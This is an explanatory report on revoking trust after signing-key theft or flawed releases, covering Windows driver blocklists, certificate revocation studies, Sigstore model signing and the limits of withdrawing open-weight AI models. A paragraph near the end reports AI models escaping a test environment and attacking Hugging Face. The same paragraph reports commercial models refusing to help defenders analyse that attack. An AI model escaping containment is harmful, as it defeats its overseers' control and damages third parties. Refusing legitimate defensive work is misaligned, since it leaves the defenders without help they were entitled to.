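In Microsoft's current system, certification and the list of exceptions determine which drivers Windows accepts in general, and the blocklist then rejects particular drivers that turned out to be flawed. Ordinary users can't make an exception for one driver, so they have to ask its maker for a certified version or turn off the whole policy. Organizations that control their machines' Secure Boot keys can approve their own drivers, including internal ones that they don't want to send to Microsoft.

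### A server that decides which AI models to load

No comparable record exists for servers that load models, so applying this comparison to AI models is an inference from Windows. A hospital's server probably suits an allowlist much better than an ordinary Windows computer does, because it needs only a few models and the hospital knows which ones. If it runs four models and updates each six times a year, someone has to approve 24 files or sets of files a year. A research group that tries 50 downloaded models a week would need 2,600 approvals a year. It would probably approve them without much checking, so it might do better with a blocklist on an isolated machine.

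The hospital's allowlist would also block altered copies of a withdrawn model. It would still need an expiry date or regular updates, in case the server loses contact with the testing laboratory.

Before enforcing the list, the hospital could copy Microsoft's evaluation mode and record for a few weeks what the server would have refused. The period should reflect how often staff use its models, because a six-week record could easily miss one used only for quarterly reports. The hospital would then discover the mistake when the next report was due.

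The four steps for Secure Boot also suggest that the hospital should install and test a replacement before it removes a flawed model. But if the flaw is dangerous enough, the hospital may have to go without a model for a while. In either case, it must also clear the old copy from the server's memory.

Backups need the same attention as Microsoft's old recovery drives. If staff restore the server from last month's backup, they may bring back both the flawed model and the old list that allowed it. Secure Boot avoids part of this problem by storing the DBX in firmware, so erasing the disk doesn't affect it. The hospital could do something similar by keeping its list on a separate machine and making the server fetch the current version before it loads any model.

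## When the signing key is stolen

A thief with a stolen signing key can approve anything in the owner's name, and every device that trusts the key will accept it. Revoking the key stops this, but may also invalidate good products that the owner signed. Two large studies of Windows software found that certificate authorities often revoked abused certificates months late, set the wrong revocation date or never revoked them. Some publishers of AI models now sign with keys that they use once and discard, which gives thieves less chance to steal one.

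### Why a stolen key is worse than one flawed product

When a testing laboratory withdraws its approval of a flawed model, it knows which files to put on a blocklist. But a thief who has the laboratory's signing key can tamper with a model and sign it in the laboratory's name, and a hospital's server will accept the signature and load the model. The laboratory can't block the tampered model until someone finds a copy, and by then the thief may have signed several more.

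When a signing key is stolen, the laboratory has to revoke the key itself. Approvals that expire after a week don't solve the problem, because the thief can renew a forged approval as easily as the laboratory renews a real one. If the laboratory has used the stolen key to sign 40 sound models, hospitals will reject all 40 until the laboratory signs them again with a new key.

### Choosing the date of revocation

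Software publishers can limit this damage with independent timestamps, like the one on the old EnCase driver. The authority that issued the publisher's certificate can revoke it from a chosen date, called the effective date. Windows then treats files signed after that date as unsigned, but still accepts files with earlier timestamps. The thief can't simply backdate a file, because the timestamping service uses its own clock.

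The revocation's effective date may be much earlier than its announcement. For example, an authority can declare in September that nobody should trust signatures made since March.

Suppose a software company gets a certificate on January 1 and a thief copies the signing key on March 10. The company releases good versions of its program on April 15 and June 20. The thief signs malicious files on May 5 and August 1. All four files have timestamps. The company discovers the theft on September 12 and has to agree with the certificate authority on an effective date for the revocation.

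| Effective date | Good release, April 15 | Malicious file, May 5 | Good release, June 20 | Malicious file, August 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 (certificate issued) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| March 10 (key stolen) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| May 5 (first malicious file) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| September 12 (theft discovered) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

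No revocation date would keep both good releases trusted and block both malicious files. Revoking from September 12 would prevent only future abuse. Revoking from May 5 seems a reasonable compromise, though if the thief also signed a file in late March that nobody has found, it would stay trusted.

March 10 is the best choice if the company knows when the theft happened. The company can sign the April and June releases again with a new key, though customers will get warnings until they download the new copies. If the company doesn't know, as is often the case, January 1 is the only safe date, but choosing it also invalidates anything the company signed in January and February. Specialists call revocation from January 1 hard revocation, and revocation from any later date soft revocation.

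### The Broken Shield

In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied how well authorities handle revocation for Windows software. There was no public register of code-signing certificates, so they extracted 145,582 from collections of signed files, including a large one from the security company Symantec. They also downloaded 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. They needed daily copies because a list gives the date a revocation takes effect but not the date the authority added it. Authorities added 2,617 certificates to the lists during that period.

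For 254 of these, the researchers could tell when antivirus companies had first detected malware signed with the certificate. Authorities revoked the certificates an average of 171.4 days later. The median was 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases, the longest lasting 1,553 days, pulled the average up. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after learning of the abuse. The researchers couldn't tell how often authorities broke this rule, because an authority may have heard about the malware long after the antivirus companies did.

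Some abused certificates escape notice. To estimate how many, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two independent samples contain n₁ and n₂ abused certificates, and p certificates appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / p. For example, if one sample contains 100 abused certificates, another contains 80, and 20 appear in both, the estimate is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400, although the two samples together contain only 160 different certificates.

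Using data from Symantec and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the researchers estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 abused certificates were in circulation and not yet revoked, depending on the week. This was on average 2.74 times the number the two sources had seen. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap between the two sources and lowers the estimate.

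Authorities also chose poor dates. They used soft revocation for 82.8% of 5,410 revoked certificates. In 132 cases the effective date fell after the certificate had expired, so the revocation had no effect on any properly timestamped file. Of the 891 soft revocations the researchers could check, 45 had effective dates later than the signing of known malware, which left 250 malicious files trusted. The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files, so the exact count is uncertain. In the worst case, the date was 1,019 days too late.

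Even a prompt revocation with the right date did not always reach users. The study found several reasons:

- 788 certificates contained no address where Windows could check for a revocation.
- 13 revocation lists were unreachable throughout the study. One company had let its list's web address lapse, and anyone could have bought it.
- Authorities added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them. One authority explained that its system dropped certificates when they expired. That does little harm on the web, where browsers reject expired certificates anyway, but it can make timestamped malware trusted again.
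- 19 certificates were on a revocation list while the authority's live query service reported them as valid. Windows believed the query service.

Windows accepts a program's certificate when it can't check it. In the researchers' tests, it showed such programs as normally signed, with no special warning.

### Certificates that nobody can revoke

A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, appeared at a security conference in February 2026. They collected 3,216,113 signed malicious files and found 43,286 abused certificates. Many of the signatures were crude fakes that Windows would flag, but 23,252 of the certificates came from authorities that Windows trusts. Of those, 11,797 had signed clearly harmful software rather than adware and similar nuisances.

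Authorities had revoked only 17.56% of those 11,797 certificates. When the researchers finished, 91,346 malicious files still passed Microsoft's signature check. An earlier study had found a revocation rate of 24%, but it covered only 111 certificates, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline.

Zhao and colleagues could attribute only 284 of the abused certificates to stolen keys. Criminals obtained others under a false or borrowed identity, and the cause is unknown for the great majority of the abused certificates. The study is therefore better evidence about how authorities respond to abuse than about how often thieves steal keys.

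The stolen keys did show how hard it is to choose a revocation date. About 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate software after the theft, as in the example above. The owners probably didn't know that anyone else was using their keys. Malware signed with a stolen key was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after it was signed.

Among 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malware, authorities set the revocation date too late for 322 (24%), which left 2,792 malicious files trusted. They used hard revocation for 69.5%, a much larger share than in the 2018 study. However, the 2018 figure included certificates revoked for harmless reasons, where soft revocation makes sense, so the practice may have changed less than it appears.

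The study's most worrying finding is that authorities can no longer revoke some abused certificates, which it calls "ghost certificates". Windows accepts a revocation list only if the authority signed it with the same key it used to sign the abused certificate. The authority's own certificate for that key eventually expires, and some authorities follow a standard that requires them to destroy the key when that happens. They then can't sign a new list, but the signatures on timestamped malware stay valid indefinitely.

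Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for this problem. In most cases the issuing certificate had expired, and 411 came from authorities that had gone out of business. A large authority confirmed that, for this reason, it could not revoke some of the certificates the researchers reported.

Zhao and colleagues want Microsoft to let authorities sign revocation lists with a separate key. Until that happens, antivirus software or a blocklist has to stop these files. A laboratory that signs AI models with timestamps could have the same problem, so it would need to remain able to revoke its signatures for as long as anyone uses the models.

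### Stuxnet, DigiNotar and Microsoft

Revoking the certificate for a stolen key can take months. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. Someone signed the first known driver with Realtek's key on January 25, 2010. A Belarusian security company reported Stuxnet on June 17, and the certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, almost six months after the signing. Researchers found a driver signed with JMicron's key the next day. Verisign revoked that certificate on July 22, probably faster because people were already investigating.

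In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. On July 10 they issued one for Google's websites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. It revoked that certificate only after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. By then it was August 29, 50 days after the intruders issued it.

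DigiNotar could not reliably list every certificate the intruders had issued, so browser makers stopped trusting the whole company. This also affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates for its own services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week to give the government time to replace them. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

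In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens, the signed statements that online services accept as proof that a user has logged in. The group read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's messages. The intrusion began by mid-May, and the State Department noticed it in mid-June and told Microsoft. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens for business email on June 27 and for the remaining affected customers on July 3, about seven weeks after the intrusion began and less than three weeks after the warning.

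The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. But it had stopped replacing such keys that year because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it also work for business email. The board also found that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained it.

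### What a signature on an AI model proves

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first full version of a common tool for signing AI models. It works with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025). A publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free public service that Meiklejohn et al. also propose using for open models. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that long-lived keys can leak and describes short-lived certificates like Sigstore's as the emerging standard.

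With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. The publisher's computer creates a new key, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to the account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a public log, which records the time. Anyone who later checks the model confirms that the signature was logged while the certificate was valid, so a thief who finds the key after the certificate expires can't use it.

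The thief can still take over the publisher's account and request a new certificate. A valid signature shows that somebody logged in as the publisher at a particular time. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, it does not show that they should have had access to the account or that the signed file is any good.

The signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that many people run compressed copies made by someone else. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but this doesn't prove that it came faithfully from the original. Outsiders could prove that by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on the website Hugging Face, and none recorded all the settings needed to do this. But when they supplied two missing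 settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Better record-keeping could therefore solve much of the problem.

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an early version of a tool that blocks unverified models from starting, and the software company Red Hat now distributes the tool.

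### How Sigstore handles a compromised account

Sigstore's certificate service is designed to make revocation unnecessary, as Sigstore's *Security Model* puts it, and signatures stay in the log forever. Each organization withdraws trust by changing its own rules about whose signatures it accepts. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic*, a guide written for ordinary software, describes the recovery in three steps:

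1. Remove the compromised account from the list of accepted signers.
2. Replace any bad software that is already running, usually by rebuilding everything and signing it with an account that is still trusted.
3. Search the public log for everything the account signed, and work out with its real owner which signatures are false.

If only one file is bad, the organization can block its hash and continue to trust the signer.

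Like hard revocation, the first step makes the hospital's server reject good models too, if only this account had signed them. The guide suggests accepting the account again once its owner has recovered it. But the thief's old signatures would then pass too, so the hospital should first block the hashes of all the false models it found in the log.

Sigstore argues that this approach avoids the usual problems with revocation lists because an organization can reliably update the one program that enforces its rules. That is true within a single company, but if 1,000 hospitals use a publisher's model, each has to learn about the compromised account and change its own rules. An automatic feed of compromised accounts and bad hashes would help, but the hospitals would have to agree on who runs it.

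### Nikon's invalid photographs

In 2025 the camera maker Nikon had to revoke certificates for a photo authenticity service only a few weeks after launching it. The service began on August 27 for the Z6III camera (Nikon, 2025). The camera signed each photograph under the C2PA standard so that newspapers and others could check where the picture came from. By September 4, Nikon had confirmed a flaw that let a camera sign pictures it had not taken. Nobody had stolen a key, but the result was similar because false pictures passed the check. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

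Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped it from issuing new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025).

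This was a hard revocation, so it also affected genuine photographs. Nikon told their owners that the attached credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof". A software company can examine its good releases and sign them again. Nikon could not do the same for the photographs, because it had not seen them taken and the camera's signature was the main evidence that they were genuine.

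The revocation also failed to stop the false pictures. Horshack found that the available checking tools skipped the revocation check by default, so his images still passed. When he forced a tool to run the check, it rejected them. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default. Nikon had meanwhile turned off its own checking service for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*, but it had no control over other companies' tools.

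### Making theft harder and recovery faster

The most common protection is to keep the key in a hardware device that signs with it but never reveals it. Industry rules now require this for certificates that sign Windows software. A thief who breaks into a publisher's computer can't copy the key, but while they control the computer, the device may sign whatever they send it. DigiNotar kept its keys in such devices, and intruders could still issue false certificates. The devices can also have flaws, as EUCLEAK showed.

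Requiring several signers makes a single break-in much less dangerous. Sigstore protects its own service with five root keys, which people in different places and organizations keep offline. Any change to the main keys needs three of the five. Suppose each root key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three is then about 1 in 100,000. The real risk is higher because the thefts might not be independent. For example, if all five holders used the same flawed device, someone who discovered the flaw could get every key. Recovering from such a theft would be very hard, because Sigstore's administrators need control of the root keys to do it.

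Public logs of signatures help a key's owner notice a theft, though they don't prevent it. If a publisher sees a signature that its staff did not make, it can report the theft the same day instead of six months later. But someone has to watch the log, and Sigstore recommends that every signer do so. Kim and colleagues proposed a similar log for Windows software, in which publishers would record the hash of each program they sign.

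Such a log would also solve the problem of choosing a date. In the software company example, the log would contain all four files signed after the theft. The company could pick out its own April and June releases, and devices could keep accepting those two while rejecting everything else signed since March 10. This works only if devices refuse any signature missing from the log, because otherwise the thief would not record the malicious files.

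Short-lived keys limit what a thief can do with a copied key, but they shift some of the risk to the publisher's account and to the service that issues the certificates. Sigstore advises protecting the account with a second login step, such as a hardware token. Anyone who stole the service's key could create signatures in any publisher's name. If that happened, the holders of Sigstore's root keys could mark the service's key as compromised from a certain time, and earlier signatures would stay valid.

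Finally, the owner should practise replacing the key, much as certificate authorities now rehearse mass revocation. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys because doing so by hand was risky, so an old key still worked when the hackers used it.

A laboratory could prepare by giving every hospital the public half of a spare key in advance and keeping the secret half offline. If a thief took the main key, the laboratory could re-sign its 40 models with the spare, send out the new signatures and then tell the hospitals to reject the old key. It might rehearse once a year by signing one harmless test model with the spare key and asking every hospital to load it. Any hospital whose server refused the test model would have lost all 40 models in a real emergency.

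## Downloaded and altered copies that no one can switch off

A developer that releases a model's weights can't switch off the copies people download. Microsoft deleted its WizardLM-2 model within hours of publishing it in April 2024, but people had already saved it and put copies back online. Users alter many of the models they download, and a blocklist that identifies the original by its hash will miss the altered versions. Hosting sites and governments can make a withdrawn model harder to get or forbid some people to use it. Licences that would make a downloaded model stop working are still mostly an idea.

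### Who controls each copy

Copies of the same model can be in several places at once, and a withdrawal order has a different effect in each.

| Where the copy is | Who can switch it off | What a withdrawal order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Ends all use there within hours |
| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company | Ends use there quickly, but each company has to act |
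| A customer's own servers | The customer | Works if the order reaches the customer and the customer obeys |
| Public downloads | Each person who has a copy | Closes the official download page, while existing copies keep running |
| Derivatives | Whoever runs them | Very little until someone recognizes what they are derived from |

Contracts that allow for restrictions and shutdowns help with the cases in the second and third rows. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care with partners who hold the weights.

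Many organizations that run downloaded models have no contract with the developer. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, it might have no list of customers to warn.

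### Why a list of hashes misses altered copies

Any change to a model's weights changes the hash, so a blocklist of hashes misses altered models, just as it misses other versions of a flawed driver. The problem is greater for AI models because altering them is a normal part of using them. A company might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data, or compress it by storing each number less precisely. Both create new files with new hashes. A company might also add an adapter, a small extra file that changes the model's behaviour. If the original files stay unchanged, their hashes still match the blocklist, so a server that checks them would catch the adapted model.

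*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over several generations. Some families are much larger. Thirteen compressed versions and five fine-tuned ones came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the fine-tuned versions led to further generations. To block the whole family by hash, IBM would have to list the files of all 146 derivatives as well as its own, and add more whenever someone published another.

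People also use derivatives of derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models that had been altered at least twice.

These family trees depend on disclosure, because Laufer and colleagues relied on each uploader to name the parent model. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its risks. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested that software had written them. A warning that IBM added to its own model's card might therefore never appear on the cards of that model's derivatives.

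Further training might remove the parent model's flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so someone has to test each derivative. Blocking the parent and all its derivatives would be quick, but it would also take away sound models.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Some companies don't tell customers which model is inside their product. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer recognized the underlying model. If Moonshot had withdrawn its model before then, Cursor's users would not have known the withdrawal concerned them.

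Researchers are developing tests that could make it routine to discover that one model was made from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one model was made by lightly customizing, or fine-tuning, another. The test measures roughly how often two models respond differently to the same prompts. A fine-tuned model usually differs less from its parent than from unrelated models. The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Many popular open-weight models are far larger, so it is unclear how well the results apply to them.

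*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to grandparents and earlier ancestors. In one kind of trial, the researchers mixed a model's two real ancestors with eight unrelated models and checked whether the method identified the ancestors. They took the correct answers from uploaders who had named the parent model, so the trials are weaker evidence of how the method performs on models whose makers hide their origins.

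Searching for unknown derivatives is much harder than picking two ancestors out of ten candidates. Suppose 500 of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face are undeclared derivatives of a withdrawn model, and a test flags 90% of derivatives but also 1% of unrelated models. The test would flag 450 derivatives and about 18,600 unrelated models, so only about one flagged model in 42 would be a derivative. If investigators could first narrow the search to 2,000 models of the right size and design, including all 500 derivatives, the same test would flag 450 derivatives and only 15 unrelated models.

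A test like this is therefore most useful when someone already suspects a particular product. It could have helped a Cursor customer who wanted to know whether Composer 2 came from Moonshot. It can't find copies on private servers that outsiders can't query.

### What happened when developers pulled released models

WizardLM-2 came from Microsoft researchers in Asia. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report in The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The researchers had skipped the toxicity test, which checks for offensive or harmful output. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, they apologized and said they were unfamiliar with the new release process. Microsoft withdrew the model because the approval process was incomplete, not because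 of a known flaw.

Microsoft deleted the model from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, but several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to both sites. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, nobody could now remove it from the internet. A cloud company called OctoAI also kept offering the model to its customers, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company chose a general name because it planned to keep replacing the model with newer ones. A customer who searched OctoAI's list for "WizardLM" could have missed it. OctoAI published the results of its own toxicity test, the check that Microsoft had missed, though it had a commercial interest in a good result.

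Stanford researchers had found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and criminals were using such models to produce more. In late August 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the removal as an apparent response to its writers pressing the hosting sites about the model. Runway, which had created and uploaded the model, called the removal a "planned deprecation" of code it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

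People downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal. Afterward, the model was still on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. It is unclear how many Hugging Face users switched to Civitai to get the model.

In 2025 Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a rape accusation against her and backed it with links to nonexistent news articles. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended (TechRadar, *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*). Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface (Android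 Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025).

Google had closed one way of reaching Gemma but did not try to withdraw the weights. In a letter published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already built the model into hundreds of applications. She wanted Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The letter also reports that Gemini, Google's hosted model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Google could improve Gemini for all its users at once, but each developer using Gemma would have to install a corrected version.

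There seems to be no prominent case from 2026 of a developer withdrawing weights it had already released. The best-known withdrawal that year, of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, involved only hosted models.

### Hosting sites and licence terms

Closing the official download page still helps, because many people will not search for another copy, and a company that follows its own security rules may refuse to use one from an unknown uploader. But announcing a removal in advance gives people time to save what they want. In May 2025, Civitai signalled that its rules would change, and users began an archiving campaign. Later that month, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users then stepped up the campaign and copied models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual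 AI Models of Real People* describes. Hosting sites could prevent some of this copying by sharing the hashes of removed models and rejecting matching uploads, though this would catch only exact copies, not altered ones.

A licence can require users to stop using a model if the developer withdraws it. A hospital or bank that takes its legal obligations seriously would comply, provided it knew about the term. However, licence terms often change as people pass models on. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models, Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative had a different licence in about 15%. Most of these changes loosened the terms. The licence for Google's Gemma, for example, requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the same agreement, but where the licence changed, the new one was most often one of two common licences without that requirement. A company that downloads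 such a derivative may never see Google's conditions.

### The House report on Chinese models

Governments can forbid particular organizations to use a model, even if they can't remove it from the internet. In the United States, the debate over such bans is mainly about Chinese open-weight models. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 (MeriTalk, 2025). It would require federal agencies to get special approval before using models from companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

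On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models. In its foreword, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme years after the first warning to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

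Press coverage, including Smalley's (2026) *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, presents the report as a warning that removing the models would take years and cost billions. The chairmen base those figures on the Huawei episode. For the models themselves, the foreword says only that replacing derivatives can take months. DoorDash gave investigators the most concrete estimate. It had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought it would need six months to replace one that was part of a larger system, but could stop most of its other uses almost at once. DoorDash knows which models it runs, but many companies would first have to find out whether a product they had bought contained a particular model, so removing that model from the whole economy could take much longer.

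One of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. These lists would help when any flawed model is withdrawn, Chinese or American, because a hospital could check whether its suppliers' products contain it.

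Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomed the report and told Smalley that companies will always neglect security to save money. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Most of the prominent counterarguments date from July, when officials were reportedly considering a much broader ban. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration that such a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead. The chairmen propose narrower restrictions, so the startups' objection applies only in part.

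Dario Amodei wrote in a statement on Anthropic's website that a ban on business use would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is convincing for flaws that help a model's user harm other people, but it doesn't apply to flaws that endanger the user. If outsiders can manipulate a hospital's patient summaries, a ban or even a clear warning could protect the hospital.

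### Licences that a downloaded model would have to renew

A renewable licence would make a model stop working unless its user regularly obtained new permission. In one possible design, the developer encrypts the weights, and protected hardware decrypts them only while the user has a valid licence for that machine. The developer can then withdraw the model by refusing to renew licences. Another design licenses the chip itself, which stops or slows down without a valid licence.

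These ideas are far from ready. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists several of the necessary parts as unsolved problems, including tamper-resistant hardware and ways to enforce limits on the use of computing power. It calls many of the tools it surveys "hypothetical and speculative". Little seems to have changed by March 2026, judging by the title of a review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. Even a finished system would not affect ordinary weights that people have already downloaded.

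Both designs also have drawbacks when they work as intended. A chip without a licence would stop running safe models along with the flawed one. Encrypted weights would allow a more precise withdrawal, but users might not be able to inspect or alter them, which is a large part of why people want open-weight models.

Another objection is privacy, because a licence server could record which organizations run a model, where and how often. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use hardware monitoring to "unreasonably surveil individuals" who use their chips for legitimate purposes. Sending only a licence number could limit this, but the issuer would still need some way to tell which machines had permission.

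Whoever issues the licences would also have a central off switch, and could use it for commercial or political reasons. After the Fable 5 suspension, some European lawmakers were already worried about Washington's power over hosted models. A renewable licence would extend that power to models that organizations had downloaded partly to avoid it. Requiring several independent issuers to agree before anyone could stop renewals would reduce the danger but slow an urgent withdrawal.

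An outage of the licence server could also stop approved copies from running. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and each hospital's server renews it weekly. The licence server could then be down for up to 23 days before any hospital lost the model, but a withdrawn model could keep running for up to 30 days. With a two-day licence renewed daily, a withdrawal would take effect within two days, but some hospitals would lose the model in any outage longer than a day. If the issuer went bankrupt and nobody took over, every copy would eventually stop.

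### Whether to approve open releases more strictly

The main argument for a stricter test is that open release can't be undone. Amodei points out that developers also find it very hard to monitor how people use an open-weight model or to keep safeguards on it. He opposes banning such models but wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He is especially worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

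In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House chairmen.

A developer should be willing to spend far more on testing a model before releasing its weights than before hosting it, because released weights can't be withdrawn. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that they have missed a serious flaw, and that such a flaw would cause $100 million of damage each month the model stayed available. If the model is hosted and the developer needs a month to find and fix the flaw, the expected damage is $5 million. If the weights are public and people keep using flawed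 copies for two years, it is $120 million. Extra testing that cuts the chance of a missed flaw from 5% to 1% would save $4 million for the hosted model and $96 million for the open one.

The expected extra damage from the open release depends on what attackers can already do. If they could cause 90% of the same damage with other open models, that figure would fall from $120 million to $12 million, and the release's benefits might easily outweigh it. This is a good reason to apply the strictest tests only to models that would add a new danger, as Amodei also suggests.

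Supporters of open models think openness makes people safer. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed, concedes that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and fix them.

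An incident in July 2026 supports part of this argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because of their safeguards, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). The attack came from a closed developer's models, and the defenders needed a model they could run themselves. The incident doesn't show that every capable model should be open, because better access to closed models for trusted defenders might also have solved the problem.

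Local fixes are most valuable when the flaw endangers the user. A hospital with the weights and enough expertise can retrain the model or add a filter without waiting for the developer. If the developer has gone out of business, this may be the only repair available. But the fix protects only that hospital unless others hear about it and install it, and a criminal who benefits from a flaw will leave it in place.

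Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. But these interests don't fully explain their positions. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, later joined the letter, and Amodei opposes a ban that would have removed some of Anthropic's competition.

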